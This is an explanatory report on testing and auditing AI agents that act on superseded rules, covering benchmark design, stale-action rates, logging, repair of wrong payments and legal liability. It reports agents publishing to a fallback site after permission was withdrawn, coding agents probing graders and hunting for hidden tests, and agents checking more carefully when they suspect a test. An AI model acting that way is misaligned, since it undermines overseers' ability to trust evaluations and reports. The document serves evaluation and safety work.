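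After code blocks an action, a model is still needed to work out what to do instead. Santos-Grueiro also gave agents software to fix and publish, then withdrew permission for the main release without telling them. When the publishing service checked only the files, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 releases without permission. When it also checked the permission, it blocked all 12, and in 11 cases the agent published to a test site instead. The agent had separate permission to use the test site, which its instructions named as the fallback. Similarly, if a $455 fare were blocked, an AI travel agent could find a $420 afternoon flight.

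For anything that spends money, code should therefore enforce the limit, and the model should decide what to do after a refusal. But code can enforce an old rule as reliably as a current one. If a developer wrote the $250 hotel limit into the payment software in February, the software will still approve a $240 room in March, even if the limit has since dropped below that. The software should read the limit from the source of record for each booking, and block the payment if it can't.

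## Testing whether an agent handles outdated information

An agent can do well on a standard customer-service test without encountering a rule that has changed. To find out whether it would still book a $240 room after the company lowers its hotel limit to $200, a developer has to lower the limit in a test and see what the agent books.

### What common tests leave out

τ-bench is the best-known test of whether agents follow company policy. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. The agent gets a written policy, some tools and a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The policy and the date stay fixed throughout. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task in the next version, τ²-bench, requires the agent either to refuse a request that breaks the policy or to make a permitted change correctly. Neither version requires the agent to check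 whether the policy is current.

Sierra released the latest version of its benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds voice calls, corrections to older tasks, and a set of banking tasks called τ-Knowledge, in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, generated these documents from one structured list of products and policies to keep them consistent. Some tasks change a customer's account data partway through the conversation, but because the documents are consistent, a search is unlikely to return an outdated fee.

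Scores on these tests, high or low, are weak evidence of how well an agent handles outdated rules. *tau2-bench*, a page by the Stanford research group AIMS, reports that agents have saturated τ²-bench, so it no longer separates the best ones. On τ-Knowledge, the best agent initially completed 25.5% of tasks. Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's authors, reports in *news* that this had risen to 37.4% by May 2026. Even with exactly the right documents in its context, the best model in the original study completed only 39.7% of tasks, so many failures came from misapplying current rules.

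Other recent tests also keep the rules fixed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) supplies an operating manual and a single evaluation time. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) changes the available tools across six versions of a system, but the version does not change during a task.

### Conflicting records and expiring tokens

Two newer benchmarks come closer to testing this. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well a coding agent can build a customer-service agent. The coding agent works from a company's handbooks, emails, chats, spreadsheets and recordings, and the agent it builds then serves simulated customers. Claude Opus 5, the best coding agent tested, built agents that passed 23.9% of the tests, compared with 82.2% for agents built by an expert with access to the correct rules.

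The records can conflict, as a real company's can. The instructions for generating the emails ban phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance", so a later email just gives a different decision, and the developer has to work out from the dates and content which decision is in force. In one sample, the collection contains two revisions of a flowchart, and a separate decision log records which one replaced the other.

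Developers mostly searched these records by keyword. When the task covered the whole bank, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, and the resulting agents passed about 1% of the tests. Some tasks also left part of the requirements out of the records, so developers could get them only by asking a simulated client. Builds scored 0.16 on average when the developer asked the client no questions and 0.50 when the developer asked four or more.

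τ^τ-Bench therefore tests whether a developer can find the current rule, but not whether the finished agent copes when that rule changes, because testing ends once the developer submits the agent. The overall score also combines errors from old rules with errors from missing or misread ones.

*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower test. Its 33 tasks involve items that a tool returns for later use, such as a login token or a temporary download link. A simulated clock controls the time. If an item is issued at time *t*₀ and lasts for *d* seconds, a request at time *t* succeeds only if *t*₀ ≤ *t* < *t*₀ + *d* and the agent has copied the item exactly. One recorded failure is an update sent with an outdated ETag, the version label used in conditional writes.

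ContractBench is useful for testing agents that have to book before a quote expires or send back a version label unaltered. The best of 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs. The benchmark doesn't test what happens when a company changes its policy.

### One test item in four versions

A developer can build a test from the hotel case. On 3 March, an employee asks the agent to book three nights in Denver, choosing the hotel nearest the office from those company policy allows. Three rooms are available, at $270, $240 and $190 a night, with the most expensive nearest the office. The agent's notes from February give the limit as $250 a night. Only the travel policy differs between versions of the test.

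| Version | Limit in the travel policy | Correct room |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | $250 throughout | $240 |
| Changed before the task | $200 since 1 March | $190 |
| Changed during the task | $250 when the agent first reads it, then $200 | $190 |
| Changed with a later effective date | $250 now, $200 for bookings from 1 April | $240 |

The three prices help show which limit the agent used. In the second version, an agent that relies on its February note books the $240 room, while one that ignores the limit books the $270 room. With only two rooms, the developer couldn't tell these errors apart.

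The test needs the unchanged version because an agent could pass the second and third versions without reading any policy, either by always booking the cheapest room or by assuming that every limit in its notes has since been lowered. Both approaches fail when nothing has changed, because the employee was entitled to the $240 room. The fourth version catches agents that apply the newest announcement regardless of its effective date.

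The third version needs careful timing. *EnvOS* changes a value only after showing the agent the old one, because an agent that never saw the old value can't be relying on it. In the hotel test, the software could lower the limit when the agent first opens the booking form after reading the policy, which still lets the agent reread the policy before submitting the form. If the limit fell after the agent's last chance to check, no agent could pass, and the test would measure only whether the booking system refuses the request.

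An agent that never reads the policy will not trigger the change, so the developer should exclude that run from the third version's results. The second version will catch the same agent.

*EnvOS* used this method in two simulated office tasks. In the first, the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the clinic's location changed partway through. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases without help, in 2 of 16 when the confirmation page included a reminder and a link to the source, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location. In the second task, the agent approved insurance claims, and the policy limit fell before it calculated the payment. Opus 5 checked again without prompting and got all 10 cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. That gain was not statistically significant after correction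 for the number of tests in the paper.

The same model failed nearly every case in one task and none in the other, so a good result on insurance claims is weak evidence about hotel bookings. A company should write test items for each kind of fact its agent relies on. The clinic results also suggest fixing agents that fail the third version by displaying the current limit on the page where they confirm the booking.

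Two more versions are worth adding if time allows. In one, finance changes an unrelated rule, such as the meal allowance, and the agent should still book the $240 room. *EnvOS* includes changes of this kind. In the other, the limit falls to $200 and later returns to $250. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides for such reversals in its benchmark for updating an agent's saved procedures. It also pairs each change with tasks that the change should not affect.

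### Scoring the booking

The test should judge the agent by the records it leaves behind. In the second version, these should show exactly one booking, in the $190 room, for the right dates and employee, with no other changes. The agent's closing message is poor evidence. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that in 78% of a low-cost agent's failures on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the agent left a wrong record without any tool reporting an error, and its own account of the task did not reveal the problem.

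The "no other changes" condition is important. Δτ-Bench counts a task as a success if the agent's changes include all the required ones, so an agent that booked both the $190 and the $240 rooms would pass. Context2Agent Bench, the customer-support test in which a model builds an agent and then updates it, does fail a ticket for any unexpected change.

An agent can make a correct booking by luck. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) cites work showing that agents can skip a policy check and still leave the right records. It therefore scores whether the evidence an agent gathered before acting supported the action. In the hotel test, the developer can check the log of tool calls to see whether the agent read the current limit before it booked. The developer should report this separately from whether the booking was correct, since an agent that books the right room without reading the policy may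 book the wrong one next time.

Yuan and colleagues found a conversation in which the agent changed the database correctly but told the customer the wrong savings amount. If people act on what the agent tells them, a test should also compare the amounts in its messages with the records.

### Two error rates

An overall success rate combines two problems that need separate measures. The stale-action rate is the share of cases with a superseded fact in which the agent acts on the old version. The needless-check rate is the share of unchanged cases in which the agent re-checks even though the check wasn't worth making.

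When the limit hasn't changed, the test should still allow the agent to reread it once immediately before the commit step, because the agent can't know it's unchanged without checking. A $0.02 check is worth making before a booking that could cost the company $120 too much. A second rereading moments later would count as needless.

The test also needs cases in which the information hasn't changed and little is at stake. For example, an employee asks roughly what a flight costs, five minutes after the agent looked up the fare. With the fare and costs used earlier, the agent can rely on what it found for about 29 minutes for a question like this, so it doesn't need to check again.

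The table shows invented results for two agents, each with 100 superseded cases and 100 unchanged ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded cases completed correctly | 80 | 98 |
| Superseded cases in which it acted on the old version | 20 | 2 |
| Unchanged cases completed correctly | 100 | 82 |
| Unchanged cases with a needless check | 5 | 60 |
| **Overall success** | **90%** | **90%** |
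| **Stale-action rate** | **20%** | **2%** |
| **Needless-check rate** | **5%** | **60%** |

Agent B failed 18 unchanged cases because it kept re-checking until it ran out of steps. Which agent is better depends on how often rules change in the company's real work. Suppose acting on an old rule costs $120, having a person finish an abandoned case costs $5 in staff time, and each needless check costs $0.02. If 2% of cases involve a superseded fact, errors and needless checks over 1,000 cases cost about $481 with Agent A and $942 with Agent B. If 10% do, they cost about $2,401 with Agent A and $1,061 with Agent B.

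Readers can't do this calculation from the overall score alone. Averaging the results for changed and unchanged cases, as Cheng and colleagues did in TicToc, would also give both agents 90%. The developer should publish the counts used to calculate each rate.

An agent that books the $190 room in the version with a later effective date has applied the new rule too early. This error belongs in neither rate and has its own count.

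### How many cases the test needs

Suppose an agent handles every superseded case in a test correctly. Its true stale-action rate may still be above zero, because a small test can miss a rare error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no stale action in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough cases that an agent with a rate of 1% would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

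0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 superseded cases with no stale actions. If one stale action occurs, the developer needs 473 superseded cases in total to support the same conclusion. Unchanged cases don't count towards either number. The developer should choose the number of cases before starting, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good can get that result by chance.

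Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Opus 5 handled all 10 insurance cases correctly, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

Even a stale-action rate of 1% may be too high. If an agent makes 10,000 filings on the day a duty rate changes, and the change affects all of them, a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong filings that day. To bring the bound down to one wrong filing a day, the developer would need almost 30,000 test cases without a failure. At that scale, it is more practical to have ordinary software select the rule and to use the test to look for gaps in that software.

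The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running the Denver booking 299 times would mostly measure how the agent handles that one booking, and changing the city to Boston adds little if the agent makes the same decision for the same reason. When Yuan and colleagues ran several series of 16 updates, one mistake about halfway through a series caused eight failures, which they counted as one error that had spread. The test should vary the type of rule, the wording, the source of the old information and the time of the change.

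Repeating each case is useful because agents are inconsistent. In τ-Knowledge, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks in a single attempt, but no agent completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts. Repeats show how reliable an agent is on a given case, but running 100 cases three times does not produce 300 independent cases.

### Checking the test itself

When an agent fails, the test may be at fault. *EnvOS* lists three possibilities: the change did not happen as planned, the agent never received the update, or the grader scored the run wrongly. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) adds that an edit can turn a test into a different task. Swapping the payee in a payment test leaves the format valid, but the developer can no longer learn anything about the original test from a failure on the new version. In the hotel test, lowering the limit to $150 would rule out all three rooms, so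 the correct response would be to book nothing.

Devanathan and colleagues used several checks on Context2Agent Bench that other developers can copy.

They kept the current rule from standing out by evening out the files' modification dates and by matching documents with and without rules in length, section formatting, chat timestamps and file name patterns. If the current travel policy is always the longest file, or the only one with "final" in its name, an agent can find it without reading the dates or the approvals. τ^τ-Bench is stricter and requires the largest file in each group of records to contain no rule. It also gives its airline and retail companies new policy values, because a developer could have learned the values in the public τ-bench during training. For the same reason, a hotel test should use an invented limit.

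Many of the tickets come in pairs, known as twins. Both customers open with the same message but need different outcomes because their circumstances differ, so a default answer will fail at least one of them. Other pairs lie on either side of a threshold, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Similarly, the same request should lead to different rooms in different versions of the hotel test.

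The scripted program solved every ticket through the same interface the agents used. If it had failed a ticket, the task might have been impossible or the expected answer wrong. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for tasks that build on each other, in which the researchers replay the reference solutions in order and apply each change at its scheduled point.

It also helps to write a program that should fail. *EnvOS* uses deliberately limited scripts to confirm that a test can detect the weakness it targets. For the hotel test, a script could read the limit only once, at the start. It should pass the version in which the limit stays the same and fail the one in which it changes during the task. If it passes both, the change is not taking effect.

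People who had not seen the expected answers also checked that each Context2Agent ticket had exactly one correct outcome. This catches problems that a scripted program can miss, because the program's author may share the test author's assumptions. According to *J-tau* (2026), τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single fixed answer, even after several rounds of corrections.

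Last, Devanathan and colleagues checked the grader. They corrupted each part of the expected answers, including fields, labels, and required or forbidden actions, and confirmed that the grader rejected every corrupted version. In the hotel test, the developer would take a correct run and change the expected price from $190 to $191. If the grader still passes the run, it isn't checking the price.

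Corrupted runs may be too easy to detect when the people who built the test also design them. *EnvOS* accepted none of 26 corrupted runs designed from its rules alone. It caught 25 of 39 in a second set from an outside source, though simple log checks caught only 4 of them. Someone outside the team should therefore also try to fool the grader.

### If the agent recognises the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may check more carefully than it would in deployment, and the test will then understate how often it acts on outdated information.

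There is good evidence that coding agents look for signs of a test. In Context2Agent Bench, one agent inspected file timestamps down to the nanosecond to find pages that a script had edited, and another mentioned a "hidden test" 86 times over five stages. In τ^τ-Bench, between 17% and 42% of runs, depending on the developer's software, included at least one attempt to examine the grader or find test data or other hidden information. None of these attempts succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the developers' environment. These agents were building software and had hours to explore, so an agent booking a single room may behave differently.

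A developer can make the test harder for the agent to recognise by copying the format, names and timing of real requests, and by including changes that don't affect the task. The developer should also reset the agent's memory between cases, or the agent may learn that limits in this setting tend to fall halfway through a booking.

Evaluators can also compare an agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in live use. If it rereads the policy before 95% of bookings in the test but before only 40% of similar bookings in live use, its test results are little evidence of its real stale-action rate, whatever the reason for the gap.

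### What simulated changes cannot show

The person who writes a simulated change knows which rule is current, but a real company may not, for example if two managers disagree about whether a memo has replaced the policy page. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that every rule in τ^τ-Bench exists somewhere in the records or in the client's knowledge. Real requirements may not be written down anywhere.

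Simulated tests also contain only the changes that their designers thought of. The hotel test would not show how the agent responds when the hotel closes or the company merges with another that has its own travel policy. And because the designers choose how many cases involve a change, the test can't show how often the agent will encounter one in real use.

Replaying real changes covers part of this gap. The developer can take last year's policy updates, restore the documents as they stood the day after each one, and give the agent requests from that week. Yuan and colleagues included six historical rule changes among the 19 conditions they validated. The agent can also handle current requests with the commit step switched off, so staff can compare the booking it would have made with the one a person made. Both methods are slower than simulation and produce far fewer cases involving superseded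 information, so they are better for finding unexpected failures than for estimating a low error rate.

### A release checklist

Nobody has tested this list as a whole. A developer should be able to confirm every item before an agent books, pays or files without a person's approval.

1. The test covers each type of rule, price and instruction that the agent acts on, with all four versions of each item where they make sense.
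2. A scripted program that follows the correct rules passes every case, and one that never re-checks fails the cases it should.
3. The grader examines the final records, rejects unexpected changes and has rejected every corrupted answer.
4. No test case appears in the agent's prompts, examples or memory. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, removed one agent's results because its file of worked examples contained cases from the test.
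5. The company set the highest acceptable stale-action and needless-check rates, and the number of cases, before it saw any results.
6. The agent met both limits on distinct cases. For a stale-action rate below 1%, this means at least 299 superseded cases with no stale action.
7. The test ran with the same model, tools, prompt limits and permissions as the live agent.
8. The company will repeat the test whenever any of these changes, even if the new model is supposed to be better. On ContractBench, GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48% and GPT-5.2 in 75%.
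9. Someone will compare a sample of live actions with the rules in force at the time, and has the authority to switch off the commit step.

If the agent takes more stale actions than the test allows, it can still search, compare and prepare bookings while a person approves each one. The approval page should show the current price limit, taken directly from the source of record, next to the price.

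## Tracing, reversing and answering for a wrong action

Even an agent that passes a thorough test will sometimes act on an old rule. To repair the damage, a company has to find the affected actions, but it can rarely tell from an action which version of the rule the agent used. The agent's software therefore needs to save the rule's version at each commit step.

### What to record at each commit step

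Suppose an airline's agent handles compensation claims for delayed flights. Until noon on 10 June, the airline pays $100 for delays of three hours or more. For claims submitted from noon, it pays $150, but only for delays of four hours or more. The table uses a claim the agent paid at 14:10 to show the four most important items to record.

| Item | Example | Use in a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Delay compensation policy | Find every action that depended on this policy |
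| Version | 7 (the current version is 8) | Find the actions that relied on the old version |
| Time read | 10 June, 09:02 | Find out why the agent had the old version |
| Date of the case | Claim submitted 10 June, 13:55 | Work out which version should have applied |

In this example, the agent was still using a copy of the policy from the morning. If the record showed that the agent had read the policy at 14:10, the airline's policy system would have given it the old version, and the airline would need to fix that system instead.

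The record should also include the length of the delay, the amount, the payment reference and the person who authorised the agent to pay. AAA-ICDR, which arbitrates commercial disputes, warns in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* of cases in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that a log can help a company prove that a user authorised a purchase.

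Ordinary software should write the record, because a model can copy a version number wrongly. The airline also has to keep the text of version 7, because it can't recalculate anything from the number alone.

### Repairing 200 cases

The airline's agent handles 40 claims an hour, and nobody notices the problem until 17:00. By then it has handled 200 claims under version 7 since the policy changed. The airline can repair them in six steps:

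1. **Stop the agent.** Staff switch off the commit step and make sure that the agent now reads version 8. Otherwise, wrong decisions will keep accumulating during the repair.
2. **Search the log by version.** Staff look for every claim handled under version 7 after noon, with no end time. A search that stopped at 17:00 would miss a second copy of the agent that kept using version 7 until 17:30.
3. **Set aside the claims that the old rule governs.** Passengers submitted 12 of the 200 claims before noon, so version 7 was correct for them.
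4. **Recalculate the other 188 claims under both versions.** Ordinary software can do this from the recorded delays.
5. **Decide on a correction for each group.** Staff cancel, amend or compensate where the two results differ.
6. **Record each correction next to the original action**, without overwriting it.

The fourth step might give these results:

| Delay | Claims | Old rule | New rule | Error |
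|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three hours | 108 | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Three hours to just under four | 24 | $100 | Nothing | $2,400 overpaid |
| Four hours or more | 56 | $100 | $150 | $2,800 underpaid |

Only 80 of the 200 claims need a correction. The agent paid $8,000 on the 188 claims and would have paid $8,400 under the new rule, so a manager looking at the day's total would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

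The 56 underpaid passengers should each get another $50. For the 24 overpaid passengers, the airline can cancel any payment that hasn't yet left its account. A person should decide whether to recover the other payments. Writing them off may be better, since the airline told these passengers they qualified, and recovering $100 from each could cost more than it brings in.

The corrections are also commit steps and can go wrong in the same ways. Each extra payment needs its own idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from causing a second payment. The software should also check whether staff have already corrected a claim by hand. Trying the corrections on five claims first would reveal many mistakes before they affect all 80.

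### Actions that nobody can undo

Sometimes a company can't undo what its agent did. If an agent cancels a passenger's seat under an old rule and the airline sells it to someone else, the company can only pay for another seat, which may cost more. If an agent sends out a confidential file, the company can't erase what the recipient has read. Other actions can be reversed only for a limited time, such as booking a hotel room with a cancellation deadline.

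If it will probably be too late to undo an action by the time anyone notices an error, the safeguard therefore has to come before the action. The compensation error went unnoticed for five hours. If the airline sent its payments in one batch at 18:00, it could correct all 80 before any money left, and passengers would wait only a few hours longer. Delaying actions this way takes less staff time than approving each one.

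An agent can't wait until evening to buy a non-refundable fare that expires in 20 minutes, so a person should approve the purchase first. If there are too many purchases for that, the company can limit how many the agent makes before somebody inspects a sample. At 40 purchases an hour and a loss of $90 each, five hours of errors would cost $18,000. Pausing for inspection after every 20 purchases would limit the loss to $1,800, provided the inspector checks against the current rule.

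### Correcting 53 million customs entries

The largest correction of past filings in 2026 was the refund of the IEEPA import duties. AI did not cause this correction. Importers had paid the duties because the US government required it, until the Supreme Court ruled against the duties. The refunds total about $166 billion on more than 53 million entries, which shows how much work it takes to correct filings on this scale.

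CBP, the customs agency, told the trade court that each refund would take about five minutes by hand, according to EY. For 53 million refunds, that comes to more than 4 million staff hours. CBP's existing system could change at most 10,000 lines per submission, so updating more than 1.6 billion lines would have taken at least 160,000 submissions.

CBP instead built a system called Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries (CAPE). EY's *US Customs and Border Protection details new CAPE process in ACE* (2026) describes the design:

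1. An importer or its broker uploads a list of entries.
2. The software checks that each entry exists and contains at least one IEEPA duty code. It removes entries that fail and continues with the others.
3. It deletes the IEEPA codes and recalculates the duty as if the importer had never declared them.
4. CBP has a set number of days to review the result before it becomes final.
5. The system adds interest, combines each importer's refunds and pays them electronically.

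The IEEPA codes identified the entries that depended on the rejected rule, as the version number did in the airline's log. They worked less well where importers had combined several duties on one line, because someone then had to separate the amounts by hand. An agent's log should therefore keep each rule and the amount it produced in separate fields.

Time limits and missing payment details also complicated the work. By 4 March, more than 15 million entries were past the 90-day period in which CBP could reopen them voluntarily. Only 21,423 of the 330,566 importers had finished setting up electronic refunds.

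Filing opened on 20 April. CBP began with simple, recent entries and left the complex ones for later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Refund Tool Will Go Live on April 20, US Customs Says* (2026). The first phase excluded, for example, entries that were subject to anti-dumping duties and still awaited a final calculation. Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that CBP postponed a later phase while it made sure the system wouldn't wrongly affect other duties. The third phase then cleared nearly 16 million entries in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

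CAPE had processed 252,496 declarations by 31 July, according to ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). As of August, the government had paid out more than $115 billion, but thousands of importers were still waiting in November. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the delays to technical errors, missing paperwork and purchases made through a third-party importer. The trade court certified a class action for such importers on 8 October, and the government has until 9 December to respond to their request for automatic refunds.

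AI can help with the repair. PYMNTS's *Flexport Debuts AI Tool to Streamline Tariff Refunds* (2026) describes agents that Flexport, a logistics company, offers for preparing refund claims.

### Who has to honour an agent's purchase

Under US law, an agent can't be legally responsible for a mistake, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so a person or company has to bear the loss.

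The main state law on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text that every state except New York has adopted with small variations. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* concludes that responsibility seems to fall on the user by default. It says a New York court might apply a similar federal law.

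*Section 10* of Massachusetts's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets an individual undo the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A contract can't remove this right.

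Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual". A traveller who gives correct instructions has made no such error if the agent books on an old price limit. Two legal commentaries describe the section 10 right more broadly. Future of Privacy Forum suggests that individuals may be able to avoid transactions made by a shopping agent that gave them no opportunity to correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly describes a right to reverse the transaction.

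A company whose agent books a $240 room under an old $250 limit probably can't use this right either, because the company is not an individual. Whether it can cancel then depends on the general law and the hotel's terms. The company should contact the hotel as soon as it discovers the mistake. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) says ratification, which means accepting a contract after the fact, could bind companies to deals their agents made. Letting the employee use the room could count as acceptance.

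No update to UETA for AI agents appears to be close. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the act, lists seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), and none concerns AI agents or electronic contracts.

A buyer may also try to recover the money through a bank. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, the security executive Aaron Painter says that banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the user's responsibility. The article says American Express is the only card provider that offers protection, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says this will come "in the future", and only if a registered agent has sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. Buyers should check that the protection is in force before relying on it.

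### Customs filings and tax returns

US customs law requires the importer of record, the party legally responsible for an entry, to use reasonable care when declaring the goods and the rate of duty. The importer can use software to help with this work but can't transfer the legal responsibility to it.

A CBP ruling of 16 January 2026 limits what an AI company can do for importers. It concerned a foreign company with no customs broker's licence (Finn, 2026, *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*). The company's platform connected importers with brokers, extracted data from shipping documents, suggested tariff codes and submitted a registration form for new importers (Diaz Trade Law, *Even AI Needs a License*).

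According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, an unlicensed company's AI tool may suggest tariff codes of up to six digits as general information, but it may not supply eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who have engaged a broker to file through the company's platform. An unlicensed vendor whose agent chose between the old and new duty codes for a customer's shipment would therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

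Thomson Reuters' *AI and Reasonable Care in Trade Compliance* concludes that the licensed broker or importer of record must make the final decision and "owns the determination". Thomson Reuters sells customs software, and the ruling was about who needs a licence, not who pays when a rate is out of date. Still, the conclusion fits the importer's duty of reasonable care. An importer with a log of checking the current rate before filing has better evidence of that care than one with only the vendor's assurance.

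Taxpayers are in a similar position. They sign a US income tax return under penalties of perjury, declaring it correct to the best of their knowledge. If an agent claims a deduction that has ended, the taxpayer still owes the unpaid tax, even if the vendor later reimburses any penalty.

In the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), consultant and former congressman Ryan Costello argues that vendors promote AI tax tools while passing liability to their clients. He wants the Internal Revenue Service to require disclosure and human oversight when AI helps prepare a return. He says the agency has warned taxpayers about AI-generated tax advice but has given businesses and accountants too little guidance on using the tools responsibly.

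### An international model

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) on 4 December 2024. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system to carry them out. For the $240 room, that would be the company that deployed the agent, much as under UETA. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but a United Nations explanatory text suggests that companies can also draw on it when writing their own contracts.

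### Who each party thinks should pay

A user can argue that the vendor should pay for the agent's mistakes because it built the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The bank may not be able to tell whether an agent did so, because it can see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

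Vendors rely on their contracts to limit their liability. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and required users to cover claims arising from its use. Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, so these clauses may not always protect the vendor.

The company that deploys an agent may face claims from customers and have its own claim against the vendor. It can argue that the customers approved the purchase and that the vendor's product was faulty. Denying responsibility for its own software is unlikely to work. Air Canada tried this with its chatbot and failed.

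The New York attorney's position doesn't clearly cover superseded rules. An agent that books a $240 room under an old $250 limit has followed the instructions it had. If the company never published the new limit, the vendor can reasonably blame the company. But if the company published it at noon and the vendor's software kept using a copy from the morning, the company has the stronger case. A record of which version the agent read, and when, shows which of these happened. A company can make such disputes less likely if the vendor's contract specifies how quickly the agent must adopt a published change and who pays to repair the cases it handles in the meantime.
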